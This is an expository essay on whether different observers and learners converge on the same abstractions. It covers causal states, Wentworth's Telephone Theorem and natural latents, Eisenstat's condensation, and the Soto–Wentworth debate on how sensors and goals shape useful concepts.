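Sometimes the first choice of observables is already right. Take the box with two red and two blue molecules, and suppose that at each step one of the four, picked at random, crosses to the other half. If three molecules are on the left, the number there falls to two with probability 3/4 and rises to four with probability 1/4. Neither the colours nor the earlier counts make any difference, so the total on the left is its own causal state. The number of red molecules on the left is also its own causal state, so the dynamics allow either partition. If both red molecules are there, their number falls to one with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays the same, wherever the blue molecules are.

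In other cases the observables are too coarse. A piece of iron in a magnetic field can be magnetized in either direction at the same field strength, depending on what fields it has been in before, an effect called hysteresis. An observer who measures only the applied field has to keep a history of it to predict how the iron will respond. Shalizi and Moore note that the observer can instead measure the iron's magnetization and forget the history.

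Usually, more than one variable would fill such a gap. For an ideal gas, someone who knows the pressure and volume can add either the temperature or the number of molecules and get the same macrostates. Which one to add is a practical matter. Every suitable variable may be hard or even impossible to measure, and in that case the observer can still build the causal states from past records.

Spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials, are harder. Their response to an oscillating field can vary over sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency, and some of their changes take geological ages. Shalizi and Moore's solution is to describe the material by the probabilities that it is in each of its many nearly stable arrangements. They treat the barriers between arrangements as infinite when the material has no real chance of crossing them in the time available. An observer who watches for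 longer therefore has to include more arrangements, so the right macrostates depend on how long the observer intends to watch.

Observables can also be too fine. The rod-shaped molecules of a nematic liquid crystal, the kind in many flat screens, tend to line up. A physicist might record their average direction as an arrow, but the rods behave the same when turned end over end, so the arrow would point one way or the other by chance. The physicist could merge each direction with its opposite and predict just as well, so the best description is a line without an arrowhead.

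A variable may lose all its predictive value if an observer measures it too rarely. Shalizi and Moore imagine checking the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, with its temperature and number of molecules fixed. The molecules mix so thoroughly between readings that one reading is useless for predicting the next. All the macrostates then merge into one, and there is no point in making predictions.

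### A cubic centimetre of argon

To compare a macrostate with a microstate, Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, so that internal energy is the only macroscopic variable that can fluctuate. They define predictive efficiency as predictive information divided by statistical complexity. This ratio is the share of the stored information that helps predict the future.

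| | Macrostate (internal energy) | Microstate |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1 millisecond | 1 nanosecond |
| Statistical complexity | 33.3 bits | 6.6 × 10^20 bits |
| New uncertainty per step | 4.4 bits | 3.3 × 10^20 bits |
| Predictive information | 28.9 bits | 3.3 × 10^20 bits |
| Predictive efficiency | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The macrostate takes about as much memory as a ten-digit number, while the microstate would fill about 80 million one-terabyte hard drives. Half of the microstate's information would not help predict the gas even a nanosecond later.

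Shalizi and Moore use millisecond time steps for the macrostate and nanosecond steps for the microstate, which favours the microstate. They say that the macrostate's efficiency would be close to 1 at nanosecond steps, and the microstate's would be close to zero at millisecond steps. Under their definition of emergence, a coarser set of variables emerges from a finer one if it can be predicted more efficiently. Coarse-graining can also make prediction less efficient, which Crutchfield has called "submergence".

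However, efficiency is a ratio, and in absolute terms the microstate contains about 10^19 times as much predictive information as the macrostate. Efficiency is therefore a reason to prefer the macrostate only for an observer with limited memory.

### Several levels at once

The theory also explains how thermodynamics and hydrodynamics can both be right about the same fluid. Someone who starts with local densities can't predict them from totals for the whole fluid, so the causal states must include the densities. They aren't needed if the goal is to predict only the totals. Shalizi and Moore conclude that the two descriptions coexist because people use them to answer different questions, and that neither is more objective than the other.

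Later work calls a level of description "informationally closed" if knowing the microscopic details would not help an observer who knows the level's past to predict its future. The review *Emergence* (2025) gives equilibrium thermodynamics and fluid dynamics as examples. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues compare such levels to software. When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the spins of the electrons in its transistors. They show that a system's closed levels form a lattice, a branching hierarchy in which some levels are coarser versions of others, but not every pair is related this way.

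### Two switches and a coin

Good descriptions of a system need not all lie along a single scale from fine to coarse. The thermodynamic and hydrodynamic descriptions do, since one is a coarser version of the other, but even a system of three bits can have good descriptions that do not.

Bits *a* and *b* are the positions of two light switches, one upstairs and one downstairs. Each minute, each switch has a 1% chance of being flipped, independently of the other. Bit *c* is the result of a coin toss, repeated every minute. The lamp on the stairs is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same position. One observer sees only the upstairs switch, another sees only the downstairs switch, and a neighbour sees only the lamp.

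All three have a valid Markov macrostate. The upstairs switch will be in the same position a minute later with probability 0.99, whatever happened before. The lamp changes only if exactly one switch moves, which has a probability of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. That probability is the same whichever way the switches are set, so looking at them would not improve the neighbour's prediction of the lamp.

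If a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changes with probability p at each step, its present value gives 1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2 (1 − p) bits of information about its next value. Because these bits are Markov, earlier values add nothing, so this is the total predictive information.

| What the observer sees | Statistical complexity (bits) | Predictive information (bits) | Predictive efficiency |
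|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs switch, *a* | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Downstairs switch, *b* | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lamp, whether *a* differs from *b* | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Both switches | 2 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Coin, *c* | 0 | 0 | undefined |

At any moment, any two of the first three macrostates are statistically independent. Someone who knows only the position of the upstairs switch cannot tell whether the lamp is on, because the downstairs switch is equally likely to be in either position. Three observers of the same house can therefore each have an ideal one-bit summary that doesn't help them guess either of the other two.

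They could still find out that the things they watch are connected by comparing records over time. When the upstairs switch moves, the lamp changes 99% of the time. But this would show only that their concepts are related, and would not give any of them a reason to adopt another's.

Predictive efficiency doesn't settle the matter either. Recording either switch gives an efficiency of 0.92, and so does recording both. The lamp scores a little lower and is a case of submergence relative to the two switches together. But a neighbour kept awake by the light wants to predict the lamp, and the upstairs switch alone is useless for that.

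The dynamics exclude many descriptions. The coin is the simplest case, since it has no predictive information. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues note that pure noise counts as informationally closed, because nothing at any level helps predict it, and they treat it as equivalent to a description that puts everything in one class. They also count two exact copies of the same process as one level. These corrections remove spurious levels, but both switches and the lamp remain.

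Other partitions fail because they leave out information that helps predict the future. Suppose an electrician rewires the lamp so that it is on only when both switches are up. Just after the lamp goes out, one switch is almost certainly still up, and the chance that the lamp will be on a minute later is about 1%. After a long period of darkness, both switches may well be down, and the chance is only about 0.6%. Knowing whether the lamp is on or off is therefore no longer enough, and the neighbour also has to keep track of how long it has been off. Someone who could see into the house could predict better by counting the switches that are up. This count gives three macrostates, which have the Markov property, and no coarser partition would predict the lamp as well.

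There are 4,140 ways to partition the eight microstates of the three bits. Ignoring the coin leaves four combinations of switch positions and 15 ways to partition them. Checking all 15 shows that seven have the Markov property. Two of the seven are the extremes, recording both switches exactly and recording nothing. The other five are the upstairs switch, the downstairs switch, whether they differ, how many are up, and a partition that groups "both up" with "both down" but keeps the two mixed cases separate. This fits Shalizi and Moore's statement that "Nature has no preferred questions," since the dynamics rule out more than half of the candidates but do not select one of the rest.

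### Where the levels come from

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) traces informationally closed levels to symmetries. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of the microstates that leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged. For example, flipping both switches at once leaves the lamp as it was and doesn't change the odds for the next minute. Grouping all the microstates that a set of symmetries can turn into one another always gives an informationally closed level, and a larger set gives a coarser level.

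In the two-switch example, the four combinations are like the corners of a square, and flipping one switch moves along an edge. The square's eight symmetries form ten groups, counting the whole set and the group that changes nothing. Some of these groups produce the same partition, so the ten groups produce only seven different partitions, which are exactly the ones that have the Markov property.

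Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks, simple neural networks that store patterns and settle into one of them from an imperfect starting point. The networks had 20 × 20 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every reflection and 90-degree rotation. One symmetry-based summary kept only which letter the network was approaching, and another also kept whether the letter was mirrored. The current value of such a summary predicted its value 250 steps later much better than was the case for randomly chosen summaries of the same size. However, random summaries are a weak baseline, and Rosas had built the symmetries into the stored patterns. The experiment confirms that symmetries can produce self-contained levels, but not that most levels in nature arise this way.

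The same paper considers an observer who sees the system only through noisy measurements. If the measurements respect the symmetry, the observer can update beliefs about the coarse level without having any about the fine level. A neighbour who sees the lamp through fog can still work out the odds that it is on without thinking about switches. This makes some otherwise intractable inference problems tractable, but whether it works depends on the observer's sensors as well as on the dynamics.

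A few variables turn out to be useful nearly everywhere, which still seems to favour claim (b), because this is odd if observers can start from any measurements they like. Shalizi and Moore ask why temperature is a good macroscopic variable for almost every system, even when the microscopic physics is completely different, and say that as far as they know nobody has an answer. They offer only a partial suggestion, about quantities such as energy that add up across the parts of a system. If the parts are nearly independent, their fluctuations largely cancel in the total, so in a large system the total behaves regularly and is a good thing to measure.

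Wentworth's argument from conserved quantities is another part of the explanation. A quantity that never changes predicts itself perfectly, so its predictive efficiency is 1, the highest possible. But the separate amounts of oxygen and nitrogen in a sealed box of air also have an efficiency of 1, so an observer can't use efficiency to choose which conserved quantities to track.

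## When two learners are guaranteed to share a concept

Shalizi and Moore's method starts from an observer's measurements, so it can't show that observers with different instruments will agree. The strongest case for claim (b), that the best abstraction is the same for all observers, starts from the physical system and assumes as little as possible about the observer. John Wentworth first made this case for gases. He and a collaborator later supported it with theorems about when two learners must share a concept.

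### The argument from chaos

Suppose an observer knows the position and velocity of every molecule in a litre of air, apart from a tiny error. When two molecules collide, the angle at which they fly apart depends on where they touch. If a molecule arrives a distance δ to one side of where the observer expects it, the observer's prediction of the angle at which it leaves will be wrong by roughly δ/d, where d is the diameter of a molecule. After the molecule has travelled a distance λ to its next collision, its predicted position will be wrong by about δ × λ/d. In ordinary air λ is about 70 nanometres and d is about 0.35 nanometres, so each collision multiplies the error by about 200.

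Twelve collisions take about two nanoseconds and multiply the error by 200^12, or about 4 × 10^27. An initial error of 10^-37 metres would grow to the size of a molecule in that time. That initial error is less than a hundredth of the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to stop applying. Making instruments 200 times as precise would let the observer predict only one more collision, or about 0.15 nanoseconds further.

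Only the gas's energy, number of molecules and volume stay predictable, because collisions don't change them. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth concludes that after a short time nobody can predict the gas better than with the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for how molecular speeds vary at a given temperature. Wentworth calls this argument "territory-first" because it depends on how gases behave and hardly at all on how minds work.

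Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the result as a gap between superintelligence and omniscience. Someone with practically perfect knowledge and enough computing power could simulate every molecule, but everyone else has to rely on the energy. A slightly cleverer observer would not find a slightly better quantity to use.

The argument is convincing for a gas in equilibrium, but chaos erases only what the dynamics mix. Air loses its arrangement of molecules within nanoseconds, but the letters on a printed page stay in place for centuries, so a short summary can't capture everything that survives there. Even in air, perfume can linger in one corner of a room for minutes, and predicting where people will smell it requires more than the totals.

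Most everyday concepts, such as windows, also don't correspond to conserved quantities. Wentworth proposes a weaker condition, that an observer can learn about a good abstraction from many different parts of the world. For example, a thermometer touches only a tiny fraction of the molecules in a room, but its reading is a good guide to the rest. Similarly, someone who has seen most of the windows in an office block can guess the height and tint of one they haven't seen.

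### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's first general result, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the game in which children whisper a message along a line. Each player hears only the previous player's version, so the amount of information about the original message can't increase along the line. It can't fall below zero either, so it must eventually level off, and from then on each player passes on nearly everything they know about the original. Over a long enough chain, information either disappears or is carried by something that stays approximately the same from one link to the next. For a gas, the links are successive moments and the energy is what stays the same.

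Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out a formal proof of the theorem for their 2023 critical review of Wentworth's programme. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect short summaries, but they warned that it places no limit on a summary's length. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still holds, but the "summary" is the whole message. The reviewers agreed that distant parts of our universe usually affect each other through short summaries, but thought the evidence for this came from looking at examples.

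They also objected that the theorem concerns infinitely long chains, while useful abstractions work over limited distances. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Similarly, the current position of the upstairs light switch in the earlier example gives 0.92 bits of information about its position a minute later, but only 0.56 bits after ten minutes and 0.01 bits after a hundred. The information falls to zero in the limit, even though the switch's position is useful to track for ten minutes.

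Soares similarly complained that a related theorem of Wentworth's applied only to infinitely many variables, when there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to cover finite cases.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when two learners who agree in their predictions must also have a concept in common. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known: two theories can make exactly the same predictions while describing the world in completely different terms.

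Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X1 and X2, and assign the same probabilities to every combination of their values. Each learner's model also has a latent variable, a quantity that it uses to explain the observations but that the learner does not observe directly. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

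Two properties matter:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent once the latent is known. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ), where Λ is the latent.
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. For example, suppose a dealer tosses a coin to choose between the red half and the black half of a pack of cards. The dealer draws a card from the chosen half, puts it back, shuffles, and draws again from the same half. The two cards always have the same colour, but are otherwise unrelated. Colour therefore mediates between them. It is also redundant, because anyone can read it off either card. The suit of the first card mediates too, because it determines the colour, but it isn't redundant, because the second card doesn't show the first card's suit.

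The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between the two cards, so the cards are independent given the latent. If the latent sometimes left their colour uncertain, with red and black equally likely, the cards would differ in half of those cases. But the dealer's cards always match, so Bob's latent must determine their colour. The same reasoning applies if the odds are 99 to 1, because two independent cards would still sometimes differ.

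A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least as much information. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines all the others. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same two observations, each latent determines the other, so the two carry exactly the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent comes with this guarantee. Bob can use the first card itself as his latent. It counts as a mediator because, once Bob knows the first card, the second gives him no more information about it. He could use the second card instead. Alice's latent can follow from Bob's in both cases only if it can be determined from either card alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

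The guarantee thus holds even for the worst-case learner Alice could meet, and real learners may also share concepts that aren't natural latents. But it only ensures that Bob has the information needed to work out a concept, not that he uses the concept himself. A Bob who remembers the first card has the information needed to work out the colour, but he might never have thought of sorting cards into red and black.

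### A coin and a gas

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far a case falls short. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that the two observations still share once the mediator is known. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing only one of the observations. The theorem still holds approximately, leaving someone who knows the mediator with at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable.

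In the worked example, Carol has a coin and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, since neither batch affects the other. The majority result is nearly redundant, because it will usually be the same in both batches. The two results are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and Carol gives that a probability of about 6%.

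On average, a person who sees one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem therefore implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this limit to 0.058 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The majority result is not a natural latent, because a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and one that does so 90% of the time will usually give the same majority. The natural latent is roughly the bias, but the two batches do not determine it precisely. Carol could round the bias, but if she rounds it coarsely, the two batches still share information about where it lies within the rounded range, and if she rounds it finely, she can't reliably determine the rounded value from one batch. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that some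 exact function of the observations always does nearly as well as a fuzzy latent like the bias. They announced a proof but then found a fatal flaw in it, and the problem remains open.

For a gas in equilibrium, the observations are the microstates of two well-separated regions. A cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, and someone who knew all their speeds could work out the temperature to within about a twentieth of a degree. The result is nearly the same for every region, so temperature is approximately redundant. Chaos destroys any other connection between the regions, so temperature also mediates. Wentworth and Lorell describe this example only informally, but it shows how the theorem could extend the argument from chaos. Anyone who accounts for everything the two regions have in common must have the information that temperature provides.

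The example works because the regions are large. One molecule's speed is very weak evidence of the temperature, just as one flip is weak evidence of a coin's bias, so temperature isn't redundant across single molecules. Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing many observations into two large groups, partly because the error limit they can prove gets worse as the number of separate observations increases.

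### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of their shared observations, but they may disagree about everything else. This makes it useful for comparing scientific theories. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist who wants a concept to survive future revolutions should look for natural latents where the current theory already predicts correctly. Temperature, for instance, survived as a concept after scientists rejected the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. The theorem's error limits allow for small failures of mediation and redundancy, but not for small disagreements about the predictions. Wentworth has a version that allows for these disagreements, but it concerns idealized learners that consider every computable hypothesis. The 2025 theorem gives no guarantee when one learner predicts something much better than the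 other.

Alice and Bob also have to observe the same things. A chemist with a Whifnium piston can learn the proportions of A1 and A2 from any large sample of mixed argon, so for that chemist the proportions are part of a natural latent. A chemist without the piston cannot observe the difference between A1 and A2, so the theorem does not imply that the two chemists share the concept.

Two learners who observe the same things are guaranteed to share a concept only if they also agree on how to divide those things into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are either both on the right or both on the left, each with a small random jitter. If a description lists the two positions, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Then only the centre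 of mass reveals the side, while the distance depends only on the jitter, so the natural latent vanishes even though the particles haven't changed.

Wentworth replied that the universe strongly favours some divisions, because things mainly affect their neighbours. No animal's senses mix together five distant patches of space. Physicists who look for redundant records in quantum theory face a similar choice and have also appealed to location in space. The critics were not convinced, since centres of mass are a reasonable way to describe particles. Locality does rule out many strange divisions, and it probably explains why different animals perceive much the same objects. But it doesn't determine how big the parts should be or which ones to compare. If a movable piston separates two gases, they reach the same pressure but can keep different temperatures. Pressure is then natural across the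 two gases, while both pressure and temperature are natural within each gas.

The theorem also requires Bob's latent to account for everything the observations have in common. A card player who cares only whether each card is a jack, queen or king has no use for colour, because these are equally common in the red and black halves of the pack. This player doesn't need to explain why the colours match, so the theorem doesn't apply. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that real minds will often use natural latents anyway. A mind with limited bandwidth benefits from the smallest summary that connects one part of the world to another, and a mind that can't trust any single input benefits from information it can get from several. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about actual learners, as in claim (c), and the theorem does not prove it.

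A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* raises a related objection that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how a particular mind is built. A concept that depends on people can still be a natural latent. Laws exist only because people uphold them, but any large group of police officers and judges in a country will reveal roughly what its laws are. An alien would need the concept of law to explain why these officials behave so similarly. Humour is a harder case, because people disagree about what is funny and much of what they share may lie in how their brains work. An alien might predict when people laugh without grouping jokes as people do.

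Finally, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value. Many familiar relationships don't meet this condition. For example, tall parents tend to have tall children, but a parent's height doesn't determine anything about the child's height with certainty. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias don't have even an approximate natural latent, because no single flip reveals the bias.

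Soares thought the biggest gap in Wentworth's earlier theorems was that they showed what follows if a short summary exists, but not why the world allows such summaries so often. Wentworth agreed that there was a gap, and the 2025 theorem doesn't fill it. Soares also expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would decide which ones it used. That is compatible with Wentworth's weaker view that all observers choose from the same set, but it makes the set less useful for predicting what any given observer will think.

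Even when a natural latent exists and both learners have the information, translating between their concepts may be impractical. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that an encrypted message contains the same information as the original but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. The theorem ignores how much computation translation takes, so it counts two such learners as sharing a concept. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* lists as an open problem what form minds should use to represent natural latents. Another open problem is how to find the laws that connect natural latents, since someone can know that pressure and temperature matter without knowing the gas law.

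### Information that no single part holds

Some of the most familiar concepts fail the redundancy condition. You can't tell from any single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog, because the same atom could be part of a cat. Larger pieces often don't help much either, unless they contain DNA. A finely engineered machine is an even clearer case, since one of its arms might be in the same position whether the machine was digging or walking. The information is in how the parts fit together, as in the earlier example, where you need to know the positions of both light switches to tell whether the lamp is on.

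One response is to weaken the condition that every part must reveal the latent, and require only that the latent can still be recovered after leaving out any one part. A dog meets this condition, since it is still recognizable with one atom missing. However, the condition is too weak, because people can recognize a dog from far fewer atoms. An intermediate condition would be that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms are enough.

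A technique from cryptography poses a problem for this. It can split a secret so that any 2% of the pieces reveal it but no single piece reveals anything, which would make all sorts of artificial secrets count as natural. Wentworth and Lorell hope that limiting how much information each piece can hold would exclude such cases, because the constructions they have in mind need enormous pieces. They haven't proved this, and how to treat information spread across many parts remains an open problem.

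Another option is to compare the same dog at different times. Almost any moment of a video shows that it is a dog, so the concept is redundant across moments even if it isn't redundant across atoms. This handles lasting objects well, but the result again depends on how the learners divide up their observations.

### Condensation

Natural latents describe a single quantity that several observations have in common. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, applies to a whole system of concepts at different levels. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible. Questions about fluids and about animal populations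 both involve differential equations, so that material is best kept in its own notebook, tagged with both kinds of question.

Ordinary data compression instead aims to make the whole collection as short as possible, even if someone has to unpack all of it to answer one question. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski describes the advantage of condensation as "local relevance", meaning that small parts of the information are enough to answer typical questions.

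Suppose that three newspapers report on an election. All three print which of two parties won nationally. The two northern papers also print which party won the north, and each of the three papers prints the winner of its own town's race for mayor. If all these results are independent and each is a fair toss-up, there are five bits of news. The clerk could keep everything in one notebook, copy out each newspaper separately, or sort the results by which papers need them:

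| Papers requested | Bits of news in them | One big notebook | One notebook per paper | Sorted notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One northern paper | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The southern paper | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both northern papers | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Only the sorted notebooks let the clerk fill every request without carrying more than it requires. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang explain in *A summary of condensation* that every latent must be readable from any one of the observations it contributes to, a condition much like redundancy. Latents at the same level must also be independent once the levels above them are known.

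The three newspapers have no natural latent in common. The national result is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the two northern papers also share the northern result. Condensation can still describe all three. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is the special case of condensation with only one shared level.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem covers any two learners who each find a perfect condensation of the same variables. The two learners' versions of a latent, each taken together with all the latents above it, determine each other, but individual latents need not match. In the election example, one clerk might record who won the north, while another records whether the north voted for the national winner. The second clerk's notebooks are just as efficient, and anyone who knows the national result can translate between the two. But the clerks have divided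 the same information into different concepts, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either division.

Gillen and Chiang also apply the method to 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most small sets of points, because recovering a late point requires everything before it. A model with separate latents for clusters and groups does much better, but not perfectly, because a few points don't determine a cluster's centre exactly. Condensation thus works best where a few observations are enough to identify a concept.

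For the harder, imperfect cases, Eisenstat proposes a standard for "almost perfect" condensation in *Research directions in condensation*. Eisenstat reports, without giving proofs, that under this standard the latents in both models should pair off one to one if they affect sufficiently different sets of observations, and that otherwise a small group of latents in one model determines each latent in the other.

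A random walk shows why the weaker result may often be the best available. A walker steps left or right at random each second, and two observers might summarize the path by noting the walker's position at a few times, then at more and more times in between. Unless they choose the same times, none of their notes will match exactly. But a few of one observer's notes are usually enough to estimate what the other wrote. The observers can understand each other without sharing a vocabulary, which goes against Wentworth's suggestion that the available concepts form a discrete set.

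Eisenstat sees the same difficulty in pictures. A tree's outline depends partly on its branches, so the two are easy to separate only if the tree is much larger than each branch. He suspects that many natural examples, including the colours at different points of a visual scene, will not satisfy even the looser versions of his standard. He is still looking for less artificial examples that do.

*Elementary condensation* summarizes Eisenstat as claiming that there is a right answer about which concepts are in the data, and that any two sufficiently good learners will agree on it. This holds only once the learners have settled on the variables or, in Demski's version, the list of questions. If no question on the list concerns a topic, the learners don't need a concept for it. Demski notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame.

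### Recovering the concepts behind the data

Statisticians ask a similar question when they ask whether a hidden variable is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as renaming its values. Many hidden variables aren't identifiable. Suppose that pupils' test scores depend on mathematical and verbal ability, and that the two are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. Overall ability and the difference between mathematical and verbal ability are then also independent, and they explain the scores equally well, so no amount of test data will show which pair is real.

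Researchers therefore look for extra assumptions that exclude the alternatives. In causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causes of data such as images, data from experiments that intervene on each cause separately can be enough. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) aims to recover only the concepts people can interpret, rather than every underlying cause. It bases its definition of a concept on evidence that neural networks often encode them linearly, for example by representing a sentence's sentiment along a particular direction.

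*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind about language models, which learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. It assumes that hidden concepts z1, z2 and so on generated both a text x and the token that follows it. The model's representation of the text then has approximately the form

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z1 | x), log p(z2 | x), ...] + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. In other words, each number in the representation is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the text gives to the values of each concept.

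The guarantee holds only if the possible next tokens vary enough to reveal every dimension of the representation and the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts. The second condition resembles redundancy, since it requires the concepts to be readable from what the learner sees. It may not hold for short or ambiguous texts. For example, a reader who sees only "The bank was closed" can't be sure whether the writer means a financial institution or a riverbank.

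If the conditions hold, two language models that learn from the same kind of text will both represent mixtures of the same concepts, even if their matrices differ. Separating the mixtures into single concepts requires further assumptions. The theorem also assumes that a definite set of concepts generated the text, whereas Wentworth and Lorell require only a latent that meets their two conditions, not one that truly generated the observations. The theorem therefore shows how language models could come to agree on the concepts behind a text, but not whether a definite set of concepts generates real text.

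## How sensors, goals and computing power change what is worth abstracting

The guarantees for natural latents and condensation apply to learners who make the same observations and have to explain the same things. Real observers differ in what they can sense, what they want and how much they can compute. In February 2024 Martín Soto, an AI alignment researcher, published an exchange with John Wentworth about whether these differences undermine the natural abstraction hypothesis.

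### Pressure and a single molecule

Soto suggested that people find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns, being large-scale patterns themselves. Someone who cared only about the position of one molecule would have no use for pressure.

Wentworth disagreed that someone who wants to predict the position of one molecule in a gas needs a different summary of the earlier data. Pressure, volume and temperature summarize everything in the gas's earlier state that bears on its later state. The molecule's position is part of that later state, so the same three numbers are the right summary for predicting it too. Wentworth made an exception for someone who wants to know only the tenth binary digit of the position, which can't be predicted at all and so requires no abstraction.

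Soto replied that knowing the pressure doesn't help find the molecule. The molecules are all alike, so at any given pressure this one could be anywhere in the box. The partition of microstates by pressure is unrelated to the partition by the molecule's position, like the upstairs switch and the lamp in the earlier example.

Wentworth answered that observers' instruments determine which microstates they can tell apart, so observers can't choose which macrostates to track, except by discarding further detail. Collisions magnify every error, so predicting the molecule's position much later any better than the three numbers allow would require extremely precise instruments.

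Both are right about the molecule. In a sealed box, the best long-range forecast is that it is equally likely to be anywhere inside. This forecast uses only the volume, and knowing the pressure doesn't improve it. The best forecast also depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. Collisions scramble a molecule's direction within nanoseconds, but in still air it ends up only about a centimetre away after a second. In a one-litre cube, it takes about a minute before knowing where the molecule started no longer helps predict where it is. An observer who could tag the molecule and detect the tag would have good reason to track its rough position for that minute.

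Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's sensors. Let S be the set of partitions that an observer can detect. Pressure, volume and temperature are natural for people because they keep nearly all the useful information in S. An observer with other sensors has a different S and may need different summaries. A summary that has to serve only one goal also depends on that goal. No summary can help an observer that cares about something it can't work out from S. Evolution would rarely produce such an observer, because a goal that a creature could neither detect nor influence wouldn't benefit it. Wentworth accepted all of this.

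Wentworth hoped to use natural abstractions to find and redirect an AI system's goals. Soto asked why Wentworth wasn't worried that a system might, during training, acquire a goal about some pattern of molecules that means nothing to people, and change its concepts to fit that goal.

Wentworth replied that some goals reward general intelligence. In a board game whose winning condition the players learn only near the end, the best early strategy is to gather resources and information and to build tools that will help whatever the condition turns out to be. Such a player learns many abstractions and stays ready to learn more. Wentworth thinks people are like this, ignoring most natural abstractions most of the time but able to learn nearly any of them if they need to. He expects the same of any AI system capable enough to be dangerous.

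Soto restated this in terms of S, and Wentworth agreed. People can't see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras and now track heat almost as if they could see it. If someone's survival depended on the position of a single electron, people would look for ways to measure it too. As intelligent observers extend what they can detect, the peculiarities of their original senses and goals matter less, and their sets of partitions become more alike.

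In the discussion afterwards, Wentworth gave an example of how much observers can learn without the right sensors. Trees of the same species resemble each other so closely that something must carry the information they share. The species' typical genome does this, and it is a natural latent because the trees are nearly independent once it is known and a moderate sample of them reveals it. People could infer that this latent existed long before anyone could read DNA to find its value.

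The two therefore agree that abstractions depend on the observer and that intelligence reduces this dependence, but they left open by how much. Soto expected observers to converge but thought someone should measure the convergence across many different artificial agents. Soto also suggested removing the observer from the definition by calling an abstraction natural if it is a good summary for most observers and goals. Someone would then have to decide how to average over observers and goals, and the result would not be very useful if observers differed widely.

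Some readers thought that Wentworth had made learning sound too easy. A mind that could in principle learn any natural abstraction may still fail to understand the ones another mind uses, because new concepts build on earlier ones and a bounded mind may not have time to learn them all. The gas is also a misleading example, since almost any goal leads to the same few variables. Most situations offer a huge number of equally valid abstractions, and a bounded mind learns the tiny fraction that serves its goals. One comment asked whether anybody but a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal. An AI system that had to predict what observant Jews eat would learn it, but a mind with no reason to model those people would never do so. Wentworth could still be right that the same abstractions are available to every capable mind, but the objection undermines the hope that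 two intelligent observers will have learned the same ones.

### Swans, ducklings and bricks

Another reader thought Soto had understated how much the world limits which abstractions work. One can define a point with half of America's population on either side, but the reader called this a horrible abstraction. Pressure is a good abstraction because so much else depends on it, and almost any mind that tried to model the world would form the concept.

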